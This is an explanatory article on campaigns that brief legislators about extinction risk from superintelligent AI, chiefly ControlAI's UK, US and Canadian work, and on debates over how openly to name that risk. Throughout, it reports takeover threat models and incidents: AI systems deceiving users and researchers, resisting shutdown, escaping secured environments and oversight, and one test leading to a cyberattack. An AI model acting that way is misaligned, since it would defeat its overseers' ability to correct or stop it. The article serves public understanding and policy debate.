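# Campaigns that brief legislators on extinction risk from AI

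## What do these campaigns tell lawmakers, and what do they ask for?

Since late 2024, a handful of advocacy groups have sought private meetings with lawmakers to tell them that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and to ask them to say so in public and back a law. The most active is ControlAI, a British non-profit with campaigns in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany. In August 2026, ControlAI reported on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers since November 2024, and that more than 125 in the UK and more than 30 in Canada supported its campaign. (Lawmakers here include peers, senators and members of devolved assemblies such as the Scottish Parliament.) These are ControlAI's own counts. It publishes its supporters' names, so outsiders can check the number of supporters but not the number of briefings.

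The lawmakers at these meetings in London have usually tried ChatGPT, perhaps for help with a speech, but have had little reason to think about AI beyond that. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez estimates that this roughly describes 80 to 85 per cent of the lawmakers she had met for ControlAI by May 2025. She begins by showing them a list of people who signed a public warning in 2023, including eminent AI scientists and the heads of the companies that build the technology. If she began by asserting that AI could wipe out humanity, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a small non-profit. Some lawmakers remark on the names they recognise, as in "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains the risk and asks the lawmaker to support a campaign statement, a few sentences that ControlAI publishes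 with its supporters' names. According to ControlAI (2026), lawmakers who had never heard of the risks often leave as supporters.

### The argument

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Extinction risk here means the chance that AI kills everyone. Some campaigners also include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

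Campaigners do not all define superintelligence the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it by ability alone, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI includes the danger in its definition. The *Campaign Statement* it offers to Canadian lawmakers describes superintelligent systems as ones that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A lawmaker who accepts that wording has already granted that such systems can escape human oversight. The lawmaker can still ask whether anyone could build one, and how soon, but the definition obscures the question of whether very capable AI must also be hard to control.

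Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set out the reasoning at length in Ottawa on 1 December 2025, before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2025). Both men run Conjecture, an AI safety firm. Alfour also helped to found ControlAI, and Leahy, then an adviser to it, now directs its US work. They argued that engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line, but feed data to a neural network, using enormous computing power, and get something whose workings they largely cannot read. Leahy cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent. They said that when such a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, nobody programmed it to, and nobody knows how to rule out a repeat. They also said that companies are racing to build systems that beat every human at science, business, persuasion,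 politics and war, and are handing AI research over to AI, so that each system could help design a better one faster than people can follow. They warned that nobody could reliably switch off the resulting machines, which would then decide the future, whichever company or country had built them, and that humanity might not survive.

The danger arises if a system correctly works out that another strategy would serve its own long-term goals better than the one its developer intended. The system doesn't need to be conscious or evil, though García Martínez finds that listeners often assume it does.

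Few people dispute the campaigns' account of how engineers train neural networks, but the step from "nobody controls it" to "everybody dies" is much more contentious. Leahy gave that step one sentence in his opening statement, saying that if such systems existed and people did not control them, it would be "hard to imagine a future that goes well for humanity". In meetings of 45 minutes or less, campaigners support it largely by pointing to who else believes it, drawing on two public statements.

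### The statements of 2023 and 2025

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it. So did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, though no leader of Meta did. Hinton and Hassabis won Nobel Prizes the following year, so campaigners can now say that Nobel laureates signed the statement. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page also lists a sitting lawmaker, the US congressman Ted Lieu, among the signatories.

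Some lawmakers suspect the company heads of talking up their product to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and answers it by pointing to signatories who had nothing to sell, especially Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks.

The 2023 sentence does not mention superintelligence or specify how extinction would come about. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, spoke of future AIs that could themselves threaten human existence, but someone who mainly feared an engineered plague could also have signed in good faith. Leahy quoted the sentence in Ottawa and then told the committee that superintelligence poses this risk. Many of the signatories would agree with him, but that claim is not in the sentence they signed, and a lawmaker who has only seen the list of names may not notice the difference.

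The second text, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, is explicit on that point and adds a remedy. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public firmly supports developing it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed both texts, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since it would end once its conditions were met. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio again, along with an unusually wide range of public figures, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The list does not include Altman, Amodei or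 Hassabis, who head leading laboratories and signed the 2023 text, so campaigners can cite them on the danger but not in support of the prohibition.

Sources give different numbers of signatures. The Future of Life Institute page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a *Cheat Sheet* for people who visit American legislators gives more than 136,000.

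### Takeover, misuse and national security

Lawmakers hear three different warnings about AI, sometimes from the same person. The takeover message is that AI systems themselves could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The misuse message is that people could use AI to cause harm, as in "A terrorist could use AI to make a biological weapon." The security message, "Advanced AI is a threat to national security", may leave unclear whether the danger comes from people or from the AI. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, distinguished the first two in a speech at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, warning of risks from malicious users and from the models themselves. García Martínez recommends the speech to other campaigners as evidence that governments take loss of control seriously.

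The sentence "superintelligence threatens national security" can mean two different things. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, means that superintelligence itself could take over. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas superintelligent systems could do all three and would be "threat actors in and of themselves". Another defence specialist might use the same sentence to mean that China must not build superintelligence first. The two readings lead to opposite policies, since the second is a reason to build it faster. In Ottawa, Alfour tried to rule out the second reading by arguing that no country could control such a system, so any country that built one would endanger itself.

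ControlAI uses the language of both national security and extinction risk, which affects what readers can conclude from its supporter lists. It describes its UK supporters as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, while García Martínez describes supporters of the same campaign as having acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk. The UK campaign statement is consistent with both descriptions, but a lawmaker could believe that superintelligence threatens national security without believing that AI poses an extinction risk.

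Campaign materials also mix takeover with misuse. The *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for Congress on Alon Torres's personal website, describes AI systems escaping secured environments, deceiving researchers and crossing thresholds relevant to bioweapons, all in one sentence. A reader alarmed by it could be worried about either takeover or misuse.

### What they want, and who they are

The campaigns' request has become stricter since 2024. The UK campaign statement asks for binding regulation, meaning legal duties on the developers of the most powerful AI. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that, as lawmakers grew familiar with the subject, ControlAI turned the conversation towards a law or treaty that bans building superintelligence. Lawmakers who have signed only the UK statement have not asked for such a ban.

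The Canadian statement asks for a prohibition on superintelligence through an international agreement with verification. Leahy asked the Ottawa committee that Canada publicly recognise the extinction risk, open negotiations on a prohibition and prevent the development of superintelligence on its own soil. In the United States, ControlAI refuses to back measures that it thinks would not reduce the extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. In September 2026, its founder again argued for prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urging governments not to wait for another warning shot.

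ControlAI is one of several groups that work on this ground:

- **ControlAI**, which Andrea Miotti founded and runs, had fewer than 15 staff when it built its UK coalition.
- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)**, in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations to study how AI might escape control. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified in the Canadian hearings.
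- **The Future of Life Institute**, founded in 2014, wrote the 2025 call and has more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe.
- **PauseAI** is a grassroots movement for a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Torres drew on its materials and ControlAI's for his handouts.
- **Torchbearer Community** is a volunteer group that trains citizens to meet their legislators about existential risk from AI. ControlAI has local volunteer chapters of its own.

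### What one lawmaker can do

Halfway through one briefing, a lawmaker stopped García Martínez to ask what to do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A legislator cannot prohibit anything alone, and the actions an individual member can take vary considerably in how much time and political capital they require.

Signing commits a lawmaker least. In Canada, an email to ControlAI is enough, and the risk lies in how colleagues and voters react to seeing the lawmaker's name. A speech or an article commits the lawmaker further because it is in their own words. Browne published his as he retired from the House of Lords, when he had little to lose. Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Welsh MP from the party Plaid Cymru, would use a debate on 26 October to ask the government to restrict superintelligence.

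A parliamentary question takes some preparation, but a minister has to reply. In January 2026, according to García Martínez, peers repeatedly questioned ministers about superintelligence, including whether the government would consider a prohibition. Members of Congress, who have no question time, rely on hearings and letters. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter in which Senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions about an OpenAI test that led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

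To secure a debate, a backbencher has to compete with every other cause for parliamentary time. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported on 18 November that Lake had secured one. A debate puts the government's position on the record but does not change the law.

An amendment would change the law if it passed, and it can be attached to a bill that already has time set aside for debate. In 2026, ControlAI advised on an amendment that would let the UK government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it.

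The most these campaigns ask of a lawmaker is to introduce a bill. ControlAI has drafted one and invites MPs to introduce it. Perrigo (2026) reported in September, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that bills to ban superintelligence now exist in both Britain and the United States. The British bill comes from the MP Alex Sobel. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress*, it would also pause advanced AI until adequate safety mechanisms exist.

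Most private member's bills, which in the UK come from MPs or peers who are not ministers, fail whatever their subject. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and the rules set aside only thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, when many MPs are in their constituencies. A ballot decides who gets first claim on those days. Opponents can talk until the time runs out unless a hundred MPs turn up and vote to close the debate, and a bill that reaches the end of the day without debate goes no further if a single MP shouts "object". Few bills get through unless ministers help, or at least don't oppose them. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to back Sobel's bill, but it replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

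In Congress, the number of people who can stop a bill is a bigger obstacle than a shortage of days. Members introduce well over ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress and pass a few hundred. A committee chair can decline to take a bill up, and party leaders can keep it off the floor. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can veto it. Unfinished bills expire when the Congress ends, which for the Sanders and Casar bill is 3 January 2027.

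## Why do some campaigners name extinction while others avoid it?

Most people in this dispute think AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether to tell lawmakers so, and many choose not to. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, describes a joint submission by about ten civil society organisations to an international consultation. In private these organisations took catastrophic risk seriously, but their text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters hoped this would gain them access, and worried that an official who disagreed with one named risk would dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

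Leahy and Alfour described the reasoning behind this kind of caution in an early attack on it. The cautious campaigner thinks it would be good if companies stopped trying to build AI that matches people at everything, but doesn't expect them to, and so asks for something that might happen. The campaigner also believes that politicians who hear an extreme claim or an impossible demand will take the modest request less seriously, and so leaves out the extreme part while taking care not to lie outright. Whether this is wise depends on how lawmakers react to hearing about extinction, and on whether modest requests achieve anything useful.

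### Information or persuasion

Alfour thinks the cautious campaigners have misjudged how people react to hearing about extinction. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) he divides a campaign into four stages: getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care, and getting them to act. ControlAI gets the public's attention with adverts and politicians' attention with cold emails, then informs the politicians in person. Alfour says it more or less skips persuasion, because people already want to stay alive and so care once they learn that AI might kill them. Most of the lawmakers his colleagues meet haven't heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk. Once they have, the hard part is finding something that one member can do about it.

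Some evidence supports him. Before the campaign began, policy experts warned him that politicians would not engage with extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some advised him to talk about "current issues" instead. More than a hundred UK lawmakers have since supported a statement that mentions all three.

It is less clear that persuading legislators is easy. One reader of Alfour's article argued that a politician might sign a vague statement after a little attention and information, but that passing a law against a very profitable product requires lawmakers who share the campaigners' worldview. Another pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion on the dangers of chatbots that same month, about as many as then supported ControlAI's campaign, so perhaps a few dozen MPs will sign most things that criticise AI.

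Alfour replied that the point about laws was easy to make in hindsight, when the statements existed and the laws did not. He wants a sequence of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. The plan is sensible, but the harder acts may need the persuasion he says he can skip.

### Embarrassment and credibility

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. In his view, lawmakers will treat the fear of extinction as shameful if campaigners do, and are more likely to take it seriously when campaigners present it as an obvious and serious threat.

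His favourite example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and that this could begin within three years. The guests had underestimated him, but he already held this view before the dinner, so the story can't show that plain speech would have persuaded an official who didn't.

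Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who helped to draft it, thinks it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been watered down a little more. Soares thinks it was too weak to make sense, and describes it as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary young industry, which Soares takes as a sign that they never understood the bill to be about extinction. He argues that such a bill looks suspicious because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

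Soares admits that the veto fits both readings. He also recalls telling the drafters that a bill openly about extinction would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate, though he says this may be hindsight. If he remembers correctly, the two friends were arguing partly about whether a bill should aim mainly to pass or to help the public debate.

The friend has since been surprised by the praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Before publication, Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave qualified support and one had no time. But the security figures Soares lists as admirers in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* have all left government. Most elected officials declined to comment, and in mid-2025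 no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it in public. The blunt title evidently didn't repel security experts, but its effect on politicians, who answer to colleagues and voters, is harder to judge.

Soares's critics raised two worries about credibility. People hear "a small chance of an enormous disaster" from many causes all the time, and many have learned to ignore it. Soares agrees, and says that campaigners who think the danger is large should stop describing it as small. Another critic warned that a speaker who treats a contested claim as obvious makes the listener wonder, "Do you think I'm an idiot?", and suggested stating the concern plainly while signalling which parts are open to doubt. Soares accepts most of this. By courage he means naming the real problem, and he doesn't object to telling a senator politely that they needn't agree.

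But some people's honest view is less stark than his. One of them, who puts the risk at about 25 per cent, wrote that "this is ridiculous and should stop" would not be an honest summary of their views, because a badly designed halt could make many possible futures worse.

A more practical worry is losing access to officials. Segerie says that international institutions keep pure advocacy groups at a distance, and that officials invite CeSIA partly because it looks like a serious technical organisation. When CeSIA redesigned its website, someone persuaded it to remove the page about risks, which Segerie now considers a mistake. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee writes that moving to Washington made them more sympathetic to people who work with government. The writer agrees that campaigners who hide their beliefs make it harder for others to be honest,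 but thinks Conjecture is not quite right to talk of lying and cowardice.

*Adversarialness, honesty, attribution* proposes a compromise for meetings in Washington. The campaigner states the existential stakes in terms the other person can follow, shows how the proposals fit with nearer concerns, and then listens, without trying to convert anyone.

### Rules that miss the danger

Mikhail Samin, in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (2023), argues that everyone could end up worse off if the cautious approach works and lawmakers pass a law against AI that helps terrorists. In his example, lawmakers worry about bioweapons and about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. One company spends two billion dollars on blocking jailbreaks, and another sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both have done what lawmakers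 wanted, but they keep building more powerful systems, and the law only delays the point at which one of these systems pursues its own goals and kills everyone.

Samin also thinks such a law would be hard to fix. The campaigner would have to return to lawmakers who considered the matter settled, tell them about a much larger danger, and explain why it had never come up before. Some would have supported the law because they expected to get the economic benefits of AI a little later, once the models were safe from terrorists. They would now learn that they couldn't have those benefits, for an unrelated reason.

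Other people on the forum where he published this thought a campaigner could mention extinction and still work for a rule that companies must test models before release. Even a weak rule may slow companies down, give campaigners experience and contacts, and get politicians used to the idea that AI needs oversight. One commenter argued that flawed rules are a good start if AI improves slowly enough for smaller disasters to come first. Samin doesn't expect smaller disasters to come first, because an AI that matched the best human hackers and worked much faster could already be deadly. So people disagree about messages partly because they disagree about how much warning there will be. Soares and Yudkowsky, who think time may be short, doubt that campaigners can move lawmakers gradually from worrying about deepfakes to worrying about superintelligence.

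Samin has since become less strict about opening with extinction. According to two notes on his post, it no longer fully represents his views. After talking to policy people, he wrote that it might be fine for campaigners to use other risks to get a meeting with lawmakers, as long as they then talk about extinction in that meeting.

Soares says he has watched acquaintances warn officials about AI-enabled bioterrorism for years without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. Campaigners who warn of an AI takeover have not won a law that would prevent superintelligence either, though they have had less time.

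ControlAI argues for plain speech, but in its first year it campaigned against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this in response to Alfour's article attacking substitute issues. He called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it misled anyone, and ControlAI says that the campaign was sincere and that the organization has worked only on extinction risk since late 2024. Miotti adds that more than 130 lawmakers support a ControlAI campaign that mentions extinction by name, so the group can hardly be blurring extinction with other risks.

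### Everyday harms and a broader movement

Some campaigners who fear extinction prefer to begin with another topic because they think extinction moves too few people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking to the public directly about existential risk will not build the civil society movement that AI policy needs. A British trial by the research group Social Change Lab found that extinction was the least effective of the topics it tested at getting people to act. This evidence is about the public, and a lawmaker in a private meeting with someone who can answer questions may respond differently. But lawmakers pay attention to what voters care about, so weak public interest could matter later even if the meeting goes well.

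Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) makes the political case for campaigning on issues other than extinction. In March 2026, a march on AI companies in San Francisco over the race to superintelligence drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that campaigners will never match the industry's money and need allies who can supply votes, such as people worried about jobs, children, surveillance or data centres. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination and says his colleagues who refuse to take them are stuck.

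The *Transformer* article also raises the possibility that warnings about extinction could lead to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk. The article suggests that such an attack was perhaps foreseeable when campaigners raised the alarm before building a movement in which frightened people could do something useful. It also notes that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

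PauseAI has tried campaigning on issues other than extinction. One of its staff, replying to Soares's article, described a plan to recruit people who disliked AI for any reason, hoping they would later come to care about extinction, as some people become vegan for the environment and then start to care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The staff member now thinks PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does. This is weak evidence against a broader movement, since artists might have responded better to another artist than to PauseAI, but it suggests that people angry about one harm from AI won't automatically join a campaign about another.

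Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), expects the opposite problem, that a broad movement would grow and then forget about extinction. People who joined over jobs or energy bills would push for laws on those issues, and politicians could satisfy a general demand for AI regulation without making anyone safer from superintelligence. Useful safety policy also changes quickly, so a movement formed a few years ago around a particular limit on computing power would now be defending an obsolete limit.

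Leicht also worries about authenticity. He thinks 99 senators voted in 2025 to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws because the public opposition looked real. If AI safety funders had organised it, the industry could have called it fake. This objection applies to ControlAI's adverts and volunteer chapters as well as McCoy's coalition, but much less to private briefings. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that represent a real constituency, such as the youth organisation Encode, which has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

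Miotti doesn't want the broad coalition either, and says ControlAI avoids what he calls "omnicause anti-technologism". *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* (2026) argues that AI safety campaigners lose credibility with people who don't already agree with them whenever they take sides on unrelated matters, such as immigration. That is probably right about immigration, but jobs and data centres have more to do with AI, so it doesn't settle the argument with Sherman.

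### Would frightened governments race?

Lawmakers may believe that superintelligence would be very powerful and decide that their own country should build it first. Samin warned in 2023 that intelligence agencies would hear the message about what AI can do ten times louder than the message that it is dangerous.

Warnings about extinction have backfired before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of superintelligence was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI, according to *Transformer*. Elon Musk was worried about extinction and responded by helping to found the company, which sped up the AI race. Critics of ControlAI expect politicians to do worse, because their job is to win power and AI could give them power over rivals and citizens.

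ControlAI replies that founders and democratic institutions respond to danger differently. Altman started companies for a living and Dario Amodei did AI research, and when they learned about the danger, each did more of the same. In a democracy, many people have to agree before a government does anything bold, which should favour caution if enough of them understand the risk. Those who understood the risk would also see that superintelligence wouldn't give them any power, because they couldn't control it either.

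One critic answered that politics also produced the atomic bomb. That is true, but almost nobody in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project at the time, so the bomb is a better example of what a government does in secret than of what an informed legislature does. It also shows that informing the legislature may not be enough.

Vance is a more recent example. After reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI can end up killing nearly everyone, he was unsure whether the United States could pause if AI got out of control, because China might continue and end up in charge. Some of Soares's friends were dismayed, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was at least thinking about the right problem. Both reactions are understandable, but the friends have the stronger case on the objection about racing, because Vance understood the danger and still worried about losing to China.

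The effect of the takeover message therefore depends largely on which half of it a lawmaker believes. Someone who accepts that superintelligence would be powerful, but doubts that it would escape control, has a reason to build it. A message about misuse or security can leave lawmakers in that position, and so can a takeover briefing if they remember only the first half. By late 2026, though, AI companies had already told governments how powerful AI might become, so a briefing adds little to the temptation to build superintelligence and may be the first time a lawmaker hears the argument against building it.

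### More conversations

Some people who brief officials in Europe consider the choice of wording somewhat beside the point. One of them estimates that about 2 per cent of the policymakers they deal with have heard enough about the risk to have an opinion. Another 10 per cent or so have heard a little about it, mostly from people who dismiss it. The remaining 88 per cent, including some in important AI jobs, have never discussed it. These figures are one person's impressions, but if they are even roughly right, most officials have not yet heard either version of the message.

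Segerie argues this at greater length. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1 per cent explicitly discussed existential risk, though about 7 per cent raised something like loss of control. He guesses that perhaps five people in France regularly talk to policymakers and journalists about these risks. He cites an estimate that the United States has about 3.6 AI policy researchers for every advocate, and he would like at least as many advocates as researchers. He runs CeSIA, which does this work, and acknowledges that he would benefit from more funding for it.

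Segerie agrees with Alfour that officials lack information, but he expects far less from a single meeting. He cites studies of doorstep canvassing in which a ten-minute personal conversation shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister's adviser with twenty other priorities will probably do almost nothing after half an hour on AI. Segerie thinks officials need to hear the same thing several times, from people who don't work together, before it becomes a priority. Alfour has seen lawmakers give their support after one briefing. Both can be right, because a lawmaker can support a statement without making the issue a priority.

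Segerie thinks the field censors itself too much, and that officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reason for it will drop it when it becomes inconvenient. He would still sometimes hold back in a first meeting, for instance when an official can support a useful measure without accepting the whole argument.

### What each position predicts

If Alfour is right that people only need the information, then whether lawmakers sign should depend mostly on whether they get a briefing, and little on their party or seniority. Support should also grow faster as lawmakers see their colleagues' names. If lawmakers sign only because it carries little risk, most signatories should be people with little to lose, such as peers and backbenchers, and few should be ministers or party leaders. McCoy would expect the strongest supporters in places where voters are already angry about jobs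 or data centres. Segerie would expect support to rise with the number of campaigners making visits, and to fade where the visits stop.

Speeches are a better test of lawmakers' commitment than signatures, because lawmakers have to choose to raise the subject again. Soares expects officials who agree in private to say so in public once the subject feels normal. Alfour's critics expect most signatories to say nothing further. In early 2026, one of these critics looked up five MPs from ControlAI's list and found that only Ben Lake had said anything about superintelligence. The others had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or the climate impact of data centres, or hadn't mentioned AI at all. Five is a very small sample, and several of the campaign's successes in Parliament came later.

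The cautious campaigners predict that modest bills responding to a visible threat will attract sponsors from both parties, while a ban will attract one wing of one party. Two American bills from 2026 fit this prediction quite well. After an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed to let the government order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Two progressives, Sanders and Casar, proposed the superintelligence ban, which Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

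But the ban also asks for far more than the kill switch does, so these two bills can't show whether the message or the request put Republicans off. Nor do the campaigners split neatly between the two bills. Lieu signed the 2023 extinction statement, and *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* lists ControlAI among the bill's supporters. Britain offers a cleaner test of plain speech, because ControlAI drafted the ban that Alex Sobel introduced, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. If Alfour is right, that bill should attract MPs from well beyond Sobel's party.

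The positions differ most over what happens when opponents push back. Samin and Segerie expect lawmakers who never heard the real reason for a rule to abandon it under pressure, or to feel that they have done enough once companies comply. ControlAI expects support for a ban to hold up unusually well, because hardly anyone favours extinction. Leicht expects opponents to attack the campaigners instead, by pointing to their funders and their most extreme allies. The industry has the money to do this. By April 2026, a single network of pro-AI political committees in the United States had reported raising more than $75 million. In Britain, the opposition so far has come from the government, which has refused to support Sobel's bill. If Alfour's account is right, the lawmakers who asked the government to support the bill will keep asking.

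## What happens in a briefing?

A ControlAI briefing is one step in a larger campaign. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes writing policies that would stop superintelligence, then informing everyone who matters in a democracy, from lawmakers to civil servants and journalists, and asking each of them to take a position. The policies go well beyond the UK campaign statement. They include bans on deliberately building superintelligence and on AI that can automate AI research or hack, a licensing system, and a requirement that companies show, before running a model, that it won't use a forbidden capability. Anyone can carry out the plan without joining ControlAI.

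Campaigns brief lawmakers because lawmakers, though they don't negotiate treaties, can press the governments that do. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, explain that governments seldom take bold positions unprompted. Ministers respond to colleagues, newspapers, voters and parliament, and an international ban would require such large economic and military sacrifices that the pressure must come from many directions at once. Even in this appeal for funds, they put the chance of success at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year, and say the figure is mostly gut feeling.

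ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises organisations that test AI for dangerous behaviour, because their plans end with a report that somebody else has to act on. A similar objection applies to ControlAI, since a well-informed MP may do nothing. To address this, ControlAI keeps asking MPs for more, following the model of a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many customers move from each stage to the next. ControlAI's stages are a cold email, repeated follow-up, a meeting of about 45 minutes, a request to sign, a public statement and then action in the legislature, such as a debate or an amendment.

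Miotti and colleagues think they could give a recent graduate one of these numbers and tell them to "make it go up". To keep staff from drifting to easier subjects, they count a speech or article only if the lawmaker explicitly mentions AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence and had already been briefed by ControlAI. By this measure, they had 21 public declarations in the UK in 2026. The rule excludes speeches about job losses, but it can't distinguish lawmakers who spoke because of a briefing from those who would have spoken anyway.

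### Getting a meeting

García Martínez began with no contacts in Parliament. At first she looked for lawmakers who had already shown an interest in AI, which was slow and didn't reach many people. Then she wrote to lawmakers who had never heard of her, and more of them agreed to meet than she expected. If nobody replied, she wrote again. She says nobody has been angry with her for this and some lawmakers have thanked her, because whether they answer an email often depends on whether it is near the top of the inbox when they look. At the end of a meeting she tries to ask which colleague she should see next.

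By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 UK lawmakers, usually with a colleague from ControlAI. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026, according to García Martínez, the total had reached 126 lawmakers, plus 14 introductory meetings with only staffers.

The lawmakers she meets are probably not typical. ControlAI says its outreach began with cold approaches to all UK lawmakers (roughly 1,700, counting the devolved legislatures). By May 2026 it had held a little over 160 meetings, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by members of Torchbearer Community. Most lawmakers therefore had not attended one. Those who did may have been more curious or worried about AI than those who ignored the emails.

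Few lawmakers have anyone who could research the subject for them. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. García Martínez found that staffers knew slightly more about AI than the lawmakers they worked for, but few followed the wider debate and most said they had no time to learn. Lawmakers liked having somewhere to ask "silly questions". Several, especially MPs, told her that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

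An office without time to research AI can also do little to check what ControlAI tells it. One reader of García Martínez found her success worrying for this reason. If a small non-profit can persuade lawmakers by frightening them, the reader argued, lobbyists who offer something attractive should be able to persuade more of them. Another reader thought the first was far too cynical in assuming that lawmakers follow whoever reaches them first.

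She had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative lawmakers to feel different, but party mattered less than whether a lawmaker had studied computing, had worked on a law such as the EU's data protection rules, or had a child in the technology industry.

### Opening with the names

García Martínez opens by showing the list of people who signed the 2023 warning about extinction risk from AI. An advocate with no standing who opened with the claim alone would immediately have to defend it by talking about AI escaping its developers' control to someone who doesn't yet know how AI works.

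Lawmakers can read down the list to see who signed, and they naturally wonder why. When they look surprised or uneasy, García Martínez tells them that she felt the same and wondered what was behind the concern. Her explanation of how AI works then answers a question they already have.

Citing a list of signatories is a reasonable way for a stranger to get a hearing. Few lawmakers can assess the technical argument, and the opinions of people who have spent their careers on AI are evidence. The list can establish that serious people hold the belief, but it includes only those who signed, so it can't show how many other serious people reject it.

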